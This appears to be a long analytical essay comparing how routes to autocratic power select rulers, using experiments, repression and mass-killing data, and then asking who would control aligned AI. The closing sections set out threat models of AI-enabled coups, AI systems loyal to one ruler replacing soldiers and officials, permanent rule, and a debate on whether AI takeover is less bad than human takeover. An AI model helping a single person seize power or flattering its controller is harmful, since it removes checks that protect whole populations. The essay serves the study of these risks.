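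Applicants have to rely on a civil service's reputation because they have not yet worked in it. A corrupt service can therefore keep attracting corrupt people, and Barfort and colleagues argue that self-selection helps keep Denmark's civil service honest. Two countries are too few to establish this, since India and Denmark also differ in pay, job security and much else. But self-selection is plausible, and it is a milder version of Hayek's argument that decent people avoid posts that require cruelty. In a ruling party, it would affect who joins, before any superior has promoted anyone.

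Promotion on merit would not necessarily solve the problem, because Hanna and Wang found that choosing the ablest applicants would leave the average propensity for corruption unchanged. Students' stated attitudes to corruption did not help predict who wanted a government job. The dice task did, but probably only because the students' careers did not depend on it. If a party used the task to decide promotions, the most ambitious cheats would soon learn to report believable totals.

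Inheritance mostly avoids self-selection, because an heir does not have to apply. It keeps out people who want power for the bribes, but also those who want to do good with it.

### Leaders chosen by contest or by lot

In *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested whether winning a contest makes leaders more selfish. They thought victory confirms an overconfident person's belief that he is exceptional, whereas someone chosen by lot knows he was lucky.

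An experiment divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six, each with one leader. In a third of the groups, the leader was whoever did best on thirty general-knowledge questions. In another third, a lottery chose the leader, and in the rest, a lottery chose the leader from the three best scorers. Students counted as overconfident if they overestimated their own score. Each leader then picked one of four ways to divide money, measured in points.

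| Leader gets | Each of five followers gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

Berger and colleagues counted the last two options as selfish. The students had said beforehand how a leader should divide the money, and in about 97 percent of groups the most popular answer was one of the first two options. The next table shows how many leaders made a selfish choice. The totals are derived from the study's regression results, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

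| How the group got its leader | All leaders | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 15 of 48 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
| Lottery | 14 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 |
| Lottery among the top three | 13 of 48 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 |

Overconfident leaders chosen by lottery from the top three were much less selfish than those who had won a contest. Berger and colleagues conclude that adding some chance to a competitive selection reduces hubris. In a follow-up survey of 168 students, only 7 percent thought a selfish division was appropriate after a contest, so it is unlikely that most people believed the winners had earned a larger share.

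But the other leaders were more selfish after the lottery among the top three. Berger and colleagues leave this for future research because they define hubris as something only overconfident people can have. A follower who receives 10 points has no reason to care whether the leader was overconfident. The selection method affected which leaders were selfish but made almost no difference to how many were.

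Of the three methods, the pure lottery is the closest to inheritance. Overconfident leaders chosen by lottery were selfish about as often as contest winners (35 versus 39 percent), so the experiment gives little support to the idea that heirs are humbler than people who fought or worked their way up. An heir may also not think of himself as lucky, because courtiers have flattered him since childhood and his family may claim that God or its blood entitles it to rule.

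Berger and colleagues acknowledge that contests may also bring more overconfident people to power, an important disadvantage that their experiment could not test. Every student took the quiz, whereas people who overrate themselves are probably more likely to enter a real power struggle.

Lotteries may be more useful for stopping powerful families from controlling an appointment. Venice chose its doge, the head of the republic, through alternating rounds of drawing lots and voting, which made the result hard to arrange in advance. A ruling party could in principle draw lots among three acceptable candidates, although a losing candidate with the army's support might not accept the result.

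### Giving students more power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, studied whether people behave worse when they get more power. In their first experiment, lots made 162 Swiss business students leaders of either one or three others. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A selfish leader could gain another 50 points while costing his followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 and cost the followers 180. These were the estimated chances that a leader would choose selfishly:

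| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The assignment was random, so the leaders with more power were not a more selfish group to begin with. But they also faced greater temptation, because the fourth option was worth three times as much to them as the ordinary selfish one. When a leader made the ordinary selfish choice, each of three followers lost only 20 points, while a single follower lost 60. A leader might be willing to take 20 points from each of three people, but not 60 from one, without power having changed their morals.

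The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted three stages of five rounds each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 percent chose the selfish option. All the leaders then started with one follower and three options. Some got two more followers in the second stage and the more selfish fourth option in the third stage.

Many leaders broke the standard they had set for others. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81 percent of those who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those who did not gain power. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent and then 39 percent for leaders who gained power, but stayed at around 14 percent for the others.

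Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them against the effect of extra power. This suggests that a benign person who takes power may well behave worse once he has it, though he could still behave better than a dishonest person in the same position.

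It is less clear whether power changes people or only reveals what they were already willing to do. Selfishness rose most when the leaders got the much more lucrative option, which looks more like a response to temptation than a gradual change of character. The experiment didn't test this by taking the extra power away again. If it had, leaders who had only been tempted should have gone back to their earlier behaviour, while those whose values had changed might have stayed selfish.

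The Zurich results also suggest that people respond to how much harm they would do. Leaders there had five followers and four options, but only 29 percent chose selfishly. The milder of their two selfish choices lowered the group's total by 250 points, compared with 10 in the first Swiss experiment. The Zurich students had also answered a poll about proper conduct beforehand, so the size of the harm may not explain the whole difference.

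Some research on the psychology of power is unreliable. Bendahan and colleagues criticize earlier experiments that asked people only to imagine or remember having power, partly because participants may guess how they are supposed to respond. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and co-authors repeated a famous experiment on "power poses" with 200 people. An expansive posture made people feel more powerful but did not raise their testosterone or make them take more risks. This result doesn't directly undermine the Swiss experiments, which gave people real control over real money.

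Extra power increased selfishness more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Later research, which Dolan (2018) describes in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, also linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. But the finding needs more confirmation, because differences between subgroups are hard to estimate with only 168 leaders.

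### Expert ratings of strongmen

Psychologists can rarely test powerful politicians, so some researchers ask experts to rate them instead. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars took part, and an average of about six rated each candidate. The paper compared 14 leaders whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump, with the other 143 candidates.

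These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 4. Psychopathy here means callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse within the normal range, and Machiavellianism means a tendency to manipulate people.

| Trait | The 14 "autocrats" | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
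| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The 14 also scored lower on agreeableness, at 1.17 compared with 1.79. The gap in psychopathy shrinks from 0.90 to 0.50 when they are compared only with other right-wing candidates. This could be because right-wing politicians differ in personality from other politicians, or because the experts, who leaned slightly to the left, judged them more harshly. Nai and Toros think the danger of ideological bias is easy to overestimate.

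A more serious problem is that the experts knew what these leaders had done. They rated, among other things, whether a candidate tends to be callous or insensitive. An expert who had read about Rodrigo Duterte's support for killing drug suspects would presumably say he does, but that rating would mostly repeat what was already known about his conduct. It couldn't show that a callous personality had caused the killings, or that anyone could have spotted that personality before he took office.

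The ratings may also reflect the raters' general opinion of each politician. A single dimension accounted for 53 percent of the variation across all eight traits, with calm, agreeable and conscientious candidates at one end and those with dark traits at the other. These traits might really occur together, but the halo effect that complicates the old virtue grades for royalty could produce the same pattern. Emmanuel Macron, who was not among the strongmen, also scored high on narcissism, at above 3.5.

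The data cannot show whether different routes to power favour different personalities. Nai and Toros included only people who had competed in elections, and they note that this excludes the leaders of countries such as China and North Korea. Many of the 14 leaders governed democracies. Putin is a partial exception, since Boris Yeltsin made him acting president by resigning in 1999, but one designated successor is not enough for a comparison. A better study would rate party leaders, heirs, designated successors and winners of power struggles using only records from before they took power. Ideally, the raters would not know whom they were rating.

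### From students to supreme leaders

The worst thing a leader could do in the second Swiss experiment was leave three other students with about 20 cents each for a round. The leaders earned $59 on average and had no rivals who might overthrow or kill them. Stalin and Kim Jong Un had people killed at least partly out of fear of them, and a game about dividing money can't show how fear affects leaders. Greed may also matter less to a dictator, who can already have almost anything money can buy.

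Students also differ from the people who reach supreme power. Berger and colleagues cite research finding that chief executives are more narcissistic than students, and argue that some randomness in selection might therefore help even more among real leaders. That is possible, but a final lottery may not humble a general who has spent thirty years competing for promotion.

The experiments are most useful as evidence about ordinary people. Most of the Swiss students knew and said what a responsible leader should do, yet many did something else when they could profit from it. If that is common among people who never sought power, a candidate's promise to rule mildly is weak evidence of how he will rule, even if he means it. These students became leaders by lot rather than through ambition, so the finding applies to heirs as much as to party officials.

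## Repression, mass killing and war under different kinds of autocrat

Real dictators have far more at stake than students dividing a few dollars in an experiment, and historians know a good deal about whom they tortured, killed and attacked. But dictators aren't chosen at random, so their conduct in office is only indirect evidence of their character. If one kind of ruler has a worse record than another, he might be a worse person, face weaker checks or have more enemies to fear.

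### Repression under parties and strongmen

Researchers who compare repression across countries usually distinguish violations of physical integrity, such as torture, disappearances, political killings and political imprisonment, from restrictions on civil liberties, which limit what people can say, publish or join. A government may rely heavily on one kind and much less on the other.

Davenport (2007) examined 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that single-party regimes were generally less repressive than other autocracies, a pattern he called a "tyrannical peace". If he is right, some autocracies are better to live under than others, even if all are worse than democracies.

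*Single-Party Autocracies, Ideology, and Repression* extends the period studied to 2007 and reports little evidence of such a general advantage. Single-party regimes violated people's physical integrity less than personalist and military regimes did, but more than monarchies. The paper proposes that a party may moderate a ruler, but that its ideology can also motivate repression and its organization can help carry it out. These findings narrow Davenport's claim more than they refute it, because people were still less likely to be tortured or killed under a single party than under a personalist ruler.

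The choice of measure affects these rankings. José Alemán studied 121 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that communist regimes relied more on restricting freedoms, while military regimes relied more on extrajudicial violence. A police state that has frightened people into silence may not need to kill many in a normal year, so counting killings could make it look mild.

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, argue that parties and legislatures can even increase some kinds of violence. A dictator who brings potential rivals into these bodies has less need for broad restrictions that anger the whole population. But the rivals can use their new positions to build a following, which gives him more reason to have particular people jailed or killed. This seems to conflict with the lower level of violence in single-party regimes. One possible explanation is that many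 dictators have a party, but far fewer have one that can restrain them.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, measured personalism, the degree to which a dictator concentrates power in his own hands, instead of comparing fixed types of regime. They found that repression increases with personalism. But the result doesn't show whether the extra repression comes from the ruler's character or from his greater freedom to act on it.

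Repression also depends on whether anyone resists. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, mass uprisings happen in less than 4 percent of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign. A dictator who has never shot protesters may therefore never have faced any. When people do protest, security forces under the leader's personal control are more likely to repress them.

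### Mass killing after revolutions

Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, comes closer to comparing routes to power. He asked whether leaders who had led a revolution were more likely to start a mass killing than leaders who took office in other ways. His list of revolutionary leaders, which comes from the political scientist Jeff Colgan, includes only those who came to power through armed force or mass demonstrations and then radically changed their countries in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology and the relationship between state and religion. The list includes Stalin because he was a senior leader of the Russian Revolution, but not Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man.

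Kim defined a mass killing as a sustained government policy that kills a substantial part of a communal or political group. Across 162 countries, 41 of these killings began between 1955 and 2004. Revolutionary leaders started 18 of them, or 44 percent, although they held power in only 13 percent of the yearly observations. The chance of a mass killing beginning in a given year was about 2 percent under revolutionary leaders. It was 0.8 percent under leaders who had taken power irregularly without a revolution, usually in a coup, and 0.3 percent under leaders who had taken office by their country's normal procedures.

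Countries that have revolutions are often poor, unstable and at war, so Kim adjusted for these and other differences. Having a revolutionary leader still increased the risk roughly as much as a civil conflict did.

| Factor | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary leader | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Civil conflict | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Conflict with another state | 0.5% | 3.0% |

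Most revolutionary leaders never start a mass killing, but if these chances stayed the same for twenty years, a revolutionary leader would have about a 23 percent chance of starting one, compared with 6 percent for other leaders.

Mass killings were not significantly more likely under leaders who seized power without a revolution than under those who took office normally. Kim points out that most coups are short and fairly bloodless, and that the officers behind them seldom want to remake society. This suggests that fighting for power may be less of a warning sign than fighting for a new social order. But the estimate is compatible with anything from 60 percent lower odds of a mass killing to almost four times the odds, so it doesn't show that coup leaders are safe.

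Part of Kim's explanation is that revolutions select leaders who are committed to an ideology, willing to take large risks, and convinced by experience that violence works. The evidence is strongest for ideology. About half of the revolutionary leaders held what he calls an exclusionary ideology, one that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people. These leaders were significantly more likely to start a mass killing than the other revolutionaries, who did not differ clearly from ordinary leaders. The difference between leaders of violent and nonviolent revolutions was not statistically significant.

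Scott Straus found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa, as Kim recounts. Severe crises were most likely to escalate to genocide in countries such as Rwanda and Sudan, where leaders had defined the nation around one group. Similar crises did not lead to genocide in Mali or Senegal, where leaders had embraced pluralism. A leader's stated ideology may therefore be a useful warning, and it is often visible before he takes power, unlike his private character.

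But revolutionary leaders also tend to command disciplined organizations they built during the fighting. A coup leader might be just as brutal but not dare to order a massacre, because his soldiers could refuse. Kim acknowledges that he can't tell how much of the risk comes from the leaders' personal traits and how much from their organizations.

Kim's result also reflects more than how leaders came to power, because the definition of a revolutionary leader depends partly on what he does in office. A guerrilla commander who wins a war and then leaves property and religion alone would probably not count. A ruler who takes land from a whole class of people would be closer to qualifying, and he would also be making enemies whom he might later decide to kill.

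The risk of mass killing is highest just after the revolution, but it begins to rise again once the leader has been in office for about six years. Kim takes this as evidence that the chaos of the revolution is not the only cause. His examples of late radicalism include Stalin's collectivization of farming and Mao's Cultural Revolution. However, Stalin and Mao had by then defeated many of the colleagues who might have stopped them, so weaker checks on the leader could produce the same pattern.

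Kim tried to rule this out by controlling for a standard measure of constraints on the leader, and revolutionary leaders remained more dangerous. But Escribà-Folch and Timoneda criticize that measure because it captures only institutional limits and varies little. It could easily miss whether a politburo's members can still say no to the leader or are too frightened to.

### Where to count Stalin and Mao

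The largest death tolls of communist rule came under the leaders of strong parties. Most historians' estimates of deaths in the famine after the Great Leap Forward range from 15 million to 45 million. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. Both parties had members throughout their countries who could collect grain and report on their neighbours. In China, some provincial leaders seized extra grain to improve their chances of promotion.

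These deaths are mostly missing from the statistics. Kim's data begin in 1955, two years after Stalin died. Kim's definition of mass killing also emphasizes intent, so it may exclude a famine that officials caused without setting out to destroy a particular group. Both studies of single-party repression start in 1976, the year Mao died, so their fairly favourable results for party regimes come mainly from the time of Brezhnev, Deng and later leaders, although the period includes most of Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia.

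Data covering more years would not solve the problem if each regime kept a single label. The Soviet Union was a one-party state both in 1937, when Stalin's police were shooting hundreds of thousands of people, and in 1987, when Gorbachev was releasing political prisoners. An average of the two years would not accurately describe repression under either ruler.

A personalism score that changes over time handles this better, but it can also make party promotion look safer than it is. Suppose ten men rise to the top through parties, and two of them later take personal control and commit mass killings. Researchers who classify the ten by how they ruled would count both mass killers as personalists and find none among the eight party rulers. But all ten rose through parties, so the party route produced two mass killers out of ten.

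Researchers who want to know whether a functioning politburo protects the public should compare autocrats by how they ruled. But to find out what kind of leader a party is likely to choose, they have to count Stalin as one of the party's choices. Mao is harder to place because he rose within a party that was fighting a civil war and led it to victory before it governed the country.

### Who starts wars

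In a 2012 article and a later book, the political scientist Jessica Weeks studied which dictatorships start military conflicts. She classified the dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could hold the leader to account, and by whether the leader and his main supporters were civilians or soldiers.

| | Elite can restrain the leader | Elite cannot restrain him |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine | Boss |
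| Military | Junta | Strongman |

The Soviet Union after Stalin fits the description of a machine, and the Argentine military government that invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits that of a junta. Mao was a boss in this sense, and Idi Amin, whose army attacked Tanzania in 1978, was a strongman.

Weeks found that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were. She argued that civilian officials tend to be sceptical of war and can punish a leader who starts a foolish one. Officers in a junta can also punish their leader, but they are more inclined to see force as a normal tool of policy. Bosses and strongmen have little to fear from either group. Weeks also thought that the people who come to lead personalist regimes tend to be more willing to use force to begin with.

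Her data make these effects hard to separate. As Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain, she measured personalism by the share of "yes" answers to the questions behind Geddes's original classification, and the score changes little while a leader is in office. Comparisons between high and low scores are therefore mostly comparisons between different leaders, who may differ in character as well as in how much control they have.

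In 2015 Colgan and Weeks examined whether personalism or revolutionary origin drives conflict. The two often go together because revolutions can bring personalist dictators to power, so cases with only one of them are the most informative. Vietnam had a revolutionary government with a fairly collective leadership, and Uganda's Amin was a personalist who had led no revolution. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in the same year that Amin attacked Tanzania, so this pair of cases can't settle the question.

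A leader's earlier career is better evidence of selection than anything he does in office, because holding power can't have caused it. Kim cites research by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam, who found that leaders who had been rebels were more likely to start international military disputes. Their character might not be the reason, since former rebels may also have more loyal armies or more hostile neighbours.

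Starting a war is also a poor measure of malice. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia overthrew Pol Pot and probably saved many lives, although Vietnam acted mainly in response to attacks on its border. Other wars begin with bad information. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* gives Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as examples of disastrous miscalculation. A ruler could make such a mistake without being unusually cruel, though he would have to care little about the people who would die if he were wrong.

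### Character, checks or fear

Even if personalist rulers are more violent at home and abroad, that would not prove they are worse people, though selection is one plausible explanation. Sidelining colleagues to rule alone is a serious risk, and the ambition and ruthlessness it requires may also make a leader readier to torture people. A more scrupulous leader might leave his colleagues' powers alone and so never become a personalist ruler.

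It is also possible that personalist rulers are ordinary politicians whom nobody can stop. Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, summarize their earlier study, which looked separately at popular participation in politics, how a country recruits its leaders, and the limits on those leaders' power. Institutional limits were particularly effective at reducing mass killing, while participation without them made governments more likely to target civilians. This suggests that checks matter, but countries with strong checks may also have chosen different kinds of leader.

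Fear could produce the same pattern even if neither character nor checks mattered much. A ruler who expects a coup has reason both to take control of the police and to use them. Eelco van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation* offers such an explanation for some of the worst violence. Governments often kill civilians to deprive guerrillas of support, which should happen mainly where guerrillas are strong. But in roughly 40 percent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, the victims lived in areas the government already controlled securely. Van der Maat argues that leaders in these cases were trying to defeat rivals within their own elite.

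Better measures of personalism don't remove this ambiguity. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the 2025 study of economic growth by Blattman and colleagues covers up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010 and combines eight classifications of autocracy with six measures of personalism. Its result is therefore less likely to depend on one odd definition. But several of the measures, such as the number of people or bodies that can veto a policy, describe the checks on a ruler, not what he would do without them.

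### The same ruler before and after

The most obvious way to separate these explanations is to follow one ruler as he gains control, because his basic character probably changes less than his power does. There should be many cases to study, since personalism usually grows fastest in a leader's first years, but the results would be easy to misread.

Suppose researchers score repression from 0 to 10. Rulers whose colleagues can remove them average 2, and rulers whom nobody can remove average 6. The second group averaged 3 back when their colleagues could still remove them. So one point of the four-point gap existed before they gained control, and the other three appeared afterwards.

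The checks may have hidden what these men were like, so attributing one point to selection and three to constraint could be wrong. Perhaps only unusually ruthless people took control, and the milder rulers would have stayed at 2 even if nobody could remove them. In that case, the whole increase would depend on character, although it would not have happened without the loss of checks.

To learn whether autocrats become more repressive because they lose checks on their power or because of their character, researchers would need to study rulers who gained control by luck rather than by seeking it. One possible case is a leader whose powerful predecessor dies naturally, since the death tends to strengthen the current leader whatever he is like. Researchers could test whether repression increases in the following years. If nearly all of these leaders became much more repressive, the loss of checks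 would be enough to explain it. If only some did, character would probably matter a great deal once the checks were gone.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review several other causes of personalism that might help show how it affects repression. Rising oil income tends to increase personalism, and a ruler doesn't control the world price of oil. But oil money also pays for more police, so it could increase repression even if the ruler's colleagues kept all their power. Foreign protection may be more informative. Soviet sponsorship helped client rulers adopt measures against coups, and defence alliances make purges of the elite more likely. A reliable foreign protector should weaken a ruler's colleagues while giving him less to fear, so if he became more repressive, fear would be an unlikely explanation.

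A failed coup weakens the ruler's opponents for a time, but it also shows him that people close to him want him gone. After the coup of 1969, Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya as chairman of a council of twelve officers, whose membership hardly changed for several years. In 1975 some of its members plotted against him and failed. He had 22 officers executed in 1977, and from 1980 his agents killed Libyan exiles abroad. He had gained control and reasons to be afraid at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which made him far more violent.

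In Syria, the ruler changed but the checks on him stayed weak. Hafez al-Assad was an air force officer who took power in a coup. In 1982 his forces crushed an uprising in the city of Hama and killed many thousands of people. The forces of his son and successor, Bashar, did much the same across the country from 2011. The two men had very different careers, which suggests that how each reached the top mattered less than the situation they shared. But Bashar had learned politics from his father, so the two are not independent examples.

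Unrelated rulers make a better comparison. Sékou Touré of Guinea and Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast each ruled his country from its independence from France until his death. Thousands of people died in Touré's prison camps. Houphouët-Boigny's police tortured suspected plotters in the 1960s, but he later pardoned many of them and never killed opponents on anything close to that scale. Weak checks alone can't explain that difference. Character may be part of the explanation, but the two men also differed in how secure they were. Touré had survived a Portuguese-led raid on his capital in 1970, whereas Houphouët-Boigny had French troops stationed near his.

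## Which route would put whom in control of aligned AI

Sékou Touré needed guards for his prison camps, and Félix Houphouët-Boigny needed police officers to torture suspects. Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out his orders, and those people could refuse, delay or change sides. If an aligned AI could do their work, much more would depend on the ruler's character.

### What aligned AI would change

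Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a very small group could use AI to seize a state. The systems they have in mind outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Today, soldiers can refuse to join a coup, officials can resign or leak, and workers can strike. A ruler would face none of these risks if his soldiers, officials and workers were all AI systems loyal to him alone. He could also replace the allies who had helped him take power.

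An autocrat would probably reach that position in stages. He could use AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda long before robots could replace his army, and until then he would still need his officers. They would have good reason to move against him before they became replaceable, which would give him good reason to strike first. These years could therefore be unusually violent, even under a ruler who would be mild once he felt safe.

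AI systems would not have to obey the leader personally. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make government and military systems follow the law, but they worry that leaders would push for personal loyalty, especially during a war or another emergency. In an autocracy, much of the resistance to that push would have to come from the ruling elite. A politburo that still controlled appointments could insist that military systems accept major orders only when several of its members gave them jointly. The AI would then help enforce the party's rules against the leader. A ruler who already controlled the security forces would have little reason to agree.

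If one person did gain sole control, most constraint effects would disappear. A party leader who had behaved mildly because his colleagues could dismiss him would no longer have that reason to be mild. Selection effects would remain and might matter more, just as the ability of European monarchs seems to have mattered only when nobody could restrain them.

Sole control could also end succession. Davidson and colleagues write that a ruler might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals. Other countries could perhaps stop him if he controlled only one state, but a large enough lead in AI might let him dominate them too.

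Suppose one leader in twenty is malign and all leaders rule for equally long. With ordinary succession, a country would spend about 5 percent of its time under malign leaders, and each of them would eventually die. If AI made the current leader's rule permanent, the country would have a 95 percent chance of never having a malign leader again and a 5 percent chance of having one forever. The expected share of time under malign leaders is the same in both cases, but nobody could replace a malign leader whose rule was permanent.

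The last leader probably wouldn't be a typical one either. If nine of a country's leaders rule for four years each and a tenth rules for 36, the tenth is in power for half the time and so has an even chance of being in office when sufficiently powerful AI arrives. Thirty-six years was the average tenure of the older personalist rulers whom Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, so a personalist ruler is likelier to be the last leader than a count of past leaders would suggest.

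### What kind of person would take over

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, argues that someone who used AI to take over the world would probably be worse than the average person. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and he thinks those willing to seize power for themselves or a small group are likelier to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might also be sadistic or want revenge. (He leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI itself would be less bad, which is a separate question from who would control an aligned one.)

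Davidson adds that a person's willingness to seize power depends more on whether he respects laws and other people's freedom than on his long-term goals. Someone with generous plans for humanity could seize power to carry them out, so a seizure of power is stronger evidence that a person lacks that respect than that his goals are bad.

This argument concerns people who decide to take over, which some autocrats would not need to do. A general secretary or a king might get control of a powerful AI because the engineers who built it worked for his state. He would have gone through whatever selection process brought him to office, but not the filter Davidson describes. If he then had to push his colleagues aside to get sole control, the argument would apply to him too.

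Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue more broadly that malevolent people often rise to power. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. They name ten dictators who clearly had such traits, and five rulers of fairly autocratic states whose policies they consider relatively beneficial.

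Some routes produced rulers on both lists. Stalin and Nicolae Ceaușescu rose through communist parties, but so did Mikhail Gorbachev, who is on the better list. Kim Il Sung chose his son Kim Jong Il as successor, but Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos I of Spain, who helped dismantle Franco's dictatorship, and the emperor Hadrian arranged for Marcus Aurelius to enter the Roman succession. Mao and Atatürk both won wars. Althaus and Baumann chose famous names as illustrations, so the lists can't show how often each route produces each kind of ruler, but they do give a reason not to trust any route completely.

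Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous but have good impulse control. Such people rarely commit crimes that get them caught, so psychologists seldom study them, and they can easily lie on a questionnaire. This is a particular problem for party promotion, because thirty years of assessments would probably remove most candidates who lose their temper or steal carelessly, leaving the malign candidates who are best at hiding their malice.

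### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

Some people who think about AI risk are more optimistic about absolute power. They assume that most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm. In their view, past rulers hurt people mostly because they feared being overthrown, wanted someone else's resources, or believed false reports from frightened officials. A ruler with a loyal and very capable AI would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and could get honest advice whenever he wanted it. Even slight goodwill would then make him generous, and after many years of safety he might become a better person.

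Davidson accepts part of this. He notes that people with dark traits often treat others badly as a means to an end, and that a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less reason to do so. The killing game from the formal models partly supports him. A ruler who can never lose power gains nothing by killing a rival, because the rival is no longer a threat, though the ruler also gains nothing by sparing him.

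Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this in replies to Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that conquerors sometimes treated people decently because they needed their cooperation. Hitler tried to protect his inner circle, for example, but might have replaced even them if he could have made substitutes he preferred. Another replied that most human desires beyond physical comfort concern other people, so a ruler would want to keep people around. That makes extinction less likely, but one of the commenter's examples was a ruler who wants everyone to cower in fear of him.

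Leopold II of Belgium fits both sides of the argument. At home he was a constitutional monarch, and Belgians lived fairly freely. In the Congo, which he ruled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents used forced labour, mutilation and killing to collect rubber, and millions of people died. The Belgian parliament restrained his agents only where it had authority, which did not include the Congo. An optimist could reply that Leopold wanted money, and that a ruler with a powerful AI would not need rubber.

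The Swiss experiments on power are also mildly discouraging, because many student leaders became more selfish when they got more power, even though they had no rivals to fear. But they could gain real money by being selfish, while an all-powerful ruler might have nothing left to gain.

The optimistic argument is weakest on honest advice. An AI that reliably does what its controller intends will flatter him if he wants flattery. He would have to ask for it, but rulers have often preferred flatterers. A ruler who is comfortable and never hears criticism may also feel no need to examine his own conduct.

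*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that some motives may survive even honest advice and long reflection. Even without fear or scarcity, a sadist would enjoy others' suffering for its own sake, and a fanatic might believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer terribly.

If the optimists are right about most people, some filters matter less than they seem to. A route that favours people who would betray a rival to get ahead might do little lasting harm, because the winner would have no rivals left to betray. But it would still be just as dangerous for a route to favour sadists or fanatics. Most of the evidence about routes concerns how ruthlessly people pursue power, which is only loosely related to whether they enjoy cruelty.

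### How mild filters add up

Whether a party hierarchy with many gentle filters is safer than a single brutal struggle depends on how strongly each filter favours malign candidates. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates for any real country.

Suppose that 5 percent of candidates are malign, so the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If a malign candidate is r times as likely as any other candidate to get through a filter, the odds are multiplied by r. After several filters,

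odds = (0.05/0.95) × r₁ × r₂ × …

and the share who are malign is odds/(1 + odds).

| Filters | Odds multiplied by | Share malign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.0% |
| Four promotions, each with r = 1.2 | 2.07 | 9.8% |
| One struggle with r = 5 | 5 | 20.8% |
| Four promotions, each with r = 1.5 | 5.06 | 21.0% |
| Four promotions, each with r = 0.8 | 0.41 | 2.1% |

Four promotions that each slightly favour malign candidates can be as bad as one struggle that favours them strongly. If each promotion slightly favours decent people instead, the party does better than it would by choosing at random. Studies of Chinese officials could easily miss a one-fifth advantage for either group at each promotion, so we can't use them to tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

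The calculation also assumes that each filter works the same way on everyone who passed the last one. If early promotions remove the malign people who are bad at hiding it, later promotions may favour the remaining ones more strongly. If every promotion rewards the same skill, such as flattery, most survivors will already have it, and the later filters will matter less.

A filter can also remove humane people without adding many malign ones. Suppose that after the four promotions with r = 1.2, there is a crisis in which superiors order a massacre. A quarter of the non-malign candidates object and lose their posts, as Hossein-Ali Montazeri and Zhao Ziyang did, while no malign candidate objects. This filter has an r of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and raises the malign share only from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. But everyone willing to object has gone, so the next leader will come from those who kept quiet.

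### Five possible rulers

An autocracy could have any of five kinds of ruler when it gets a sufficiently powerful AI. The next table gives rough judgements about each kind. Those about malignity rest on much weaker evidence than those about competence.

| Ruler | Likely competence | Chance of malignity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted by a party with working norms | Fairly high | Unclear, perhaps slightly raised | Narrow in ability, unknown in character |
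| Promoted by a party, then took personal control | Fairly high, but badly informed | Raised | Wide |
| Heir by birth order | Ordinary | Close to chance, apart from upbringing | Widest |
| Loyalist chosen by his predecessor | Mediocre if the predecessor was insecure | Depends on the predecessor | Moderate |
| Winner of a purge | High at winning power | Probably the highest | Wide |

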